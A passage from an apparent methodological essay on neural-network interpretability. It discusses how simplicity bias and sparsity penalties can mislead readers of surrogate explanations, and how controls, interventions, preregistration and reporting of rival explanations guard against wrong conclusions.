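Later results are mixed. In *Occam's Rattle* (2012), Bonawitz and Lombrozo found that preschool children preferred one cause to two, although probabilities also influenced them. Adults given the same task went by probability alone. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (2017), Zemla, Sloman and colleagues found that when people judged explanations of everyday questions, they preferred those that gave more causes. Lombrozo's results suggest that people rely on simplicity most when they lack clear information about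 probabilities. Readers of surrogates usually lack this information, because they don't know how often networks use one mechanism instead of several. But these experiments weren't about neural networks, so the size of the effect on readers of surrogates is uncertain.

A sparsity penalty makes readers' preference for short explanations more harmful. The penalty favours short surrogates during fitting, so a surrogate may be short only because of the penalty, but a reader may still take its shortness as a sign that it is true.

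Suppose half of the networks an analyst studies rely on two inputs and half rely on many. A sparse search finds a two-input surrogate with 95% fidelity for every network in the first group and for 80% of those in the second. When the search returns such a surrogate, the probability that the network relies on only two inputs is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, which is only six percentage points higher than before the search. If the search always returned two inputs, whatever the fidelity, a two-input result wouldn't change the probability.

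### When simplicity is a good guide

Short explanations have a statistical advantage. There are fewer of them, so one that passes a fidelity test is less likely to have passed by chance. With 30 inputs, there are 30 ways to choose one input and 142,506 ways to choose five. If each wrong choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, we would expect 0.003 accidental passes among the single inputs and about 14 among the sets of five.

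This argument applies to accidental fits, but many of the wrong surrogates in the earlier cases fit for systematic reasons. A column that copies another will pass every test on the original data, however few candidates the analyst considered. The argument also requires the analyst to decide what counts as short before seeing the results.

A circuit's size is more informative when the search could have returned a larger circuit. In the weight-sparse models, the circuit for a nonsense pronoun rule was about three times as large as the one for the real rule. Because the search did not fix the circuit's size, this difference was evidence about the models. A search that always returned ten nodes would not have shown it.

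People can follow only a few interacting parts at once, so a correct explanation with hundreds of parts may not help anyone understand the network. This is a practical reason to keep a summary short, but it doesn't make the short summary more likely to be true.

Preferring the simpler explanation also doesn't help when two are equally simple, such as two circuits that each keep a different one of two redundant connections. Méloux and colleagues show how interventions can resolve this when two nodes, A and B, both copy the input and either is enough to make the output 1. If we set the input to 0 and force A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

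### Safeguards for analysts

Random controls take fairly little compute. For an analysis of an already trained network, they require no retraining, and some need only a random rotation of stored activations. But the control has to make the specific claim under test false. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studied maps that supposedly match the activations of one network to those of another. One standard similarity score compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so randomly scrambling the map doesn't change the score. Tests that relied partly on this score accepted 12 of 20 deliberately wrong results for Pythia models. An intervention test changed activations in one model and checked whether the mapped change had a matching effect in the other. It rejected all the wrong maps and accepted the real ones.

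Passing a control doesn't make a label right. The same study labelled SAE latents with the next token that was most overrepresented when they fired. This overrepresentation test rejected all 16 artificial latents built as controls. The researchers then ablated the latents that had passed, to see whether this harmed the model's predictions of the labelled token more than its other predictions. It did for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of control latents that fired about as often. The labels therefore contained real information, but more than half lacked support from the ablation. Some of those may still be correct, since the ablation test could miss effects that are small or that the network compensates for.

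Stating predictions in advance protects against a different error, choosing the analysis or the explanation after seeing the results. Chen found a rule for guessing the fuzzing answers by exploring the data, and it scored 0.905 on that data. That score could be too high, because the search might have picked a rule that suited those examples. Chen then fixed the rule and tested it on 500 new latents under a preregistered plan. It scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models, which is much better evidence than the exploratory score. A similar comparison on Gemma was inconclusive. Mahale also preregistered a grid of circuit searches, so the results could not influence which settings to include.

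A successful prediction supports one explanation over its rivals only if the rivals predict something else. If two trees predict that a bank's network will refuse low earners next month, and it does, the result supports both equally. Preregistration also does not remove bias in the fitting method, because a sparsity penalty written into the plan still favours the same surrogates. The most useful predictions concern inputs or interventions on which the leading candidates disagree, such as the unmatched bracket that Gao and colleagues used to make the full model give a wrong answer.

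Reporting rival explanations together shows readers that there was a choice. When there are only a few, the analyst can list them all. A list of the XOR network's 45,500 explanations or of a trillion decision trees would be useless, so it is better to report what all the good candidates share and how much they differ on the question at hand. For a lender, that could be the range of importance that well-fitting surrogates assign to race.

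An analyst who reports rival explanations without a way to test them may just leave the choice to the reader, who is likely to pick the more plausible one, as some of the data scientists in the study by Krishna and colleagues may have done. The analyst should therefore include an experiment that could distinguish the explanations, or say that no one has found one. Wu and colleagues ran such an experiment for group multiplication, testing the matrix and coset accounts on the same networks. To test the two conflicting loan explanations, an analyst could remove the bankruptcy from the application, keep everything else fixed and see whether the model's refusal score rises or falls.
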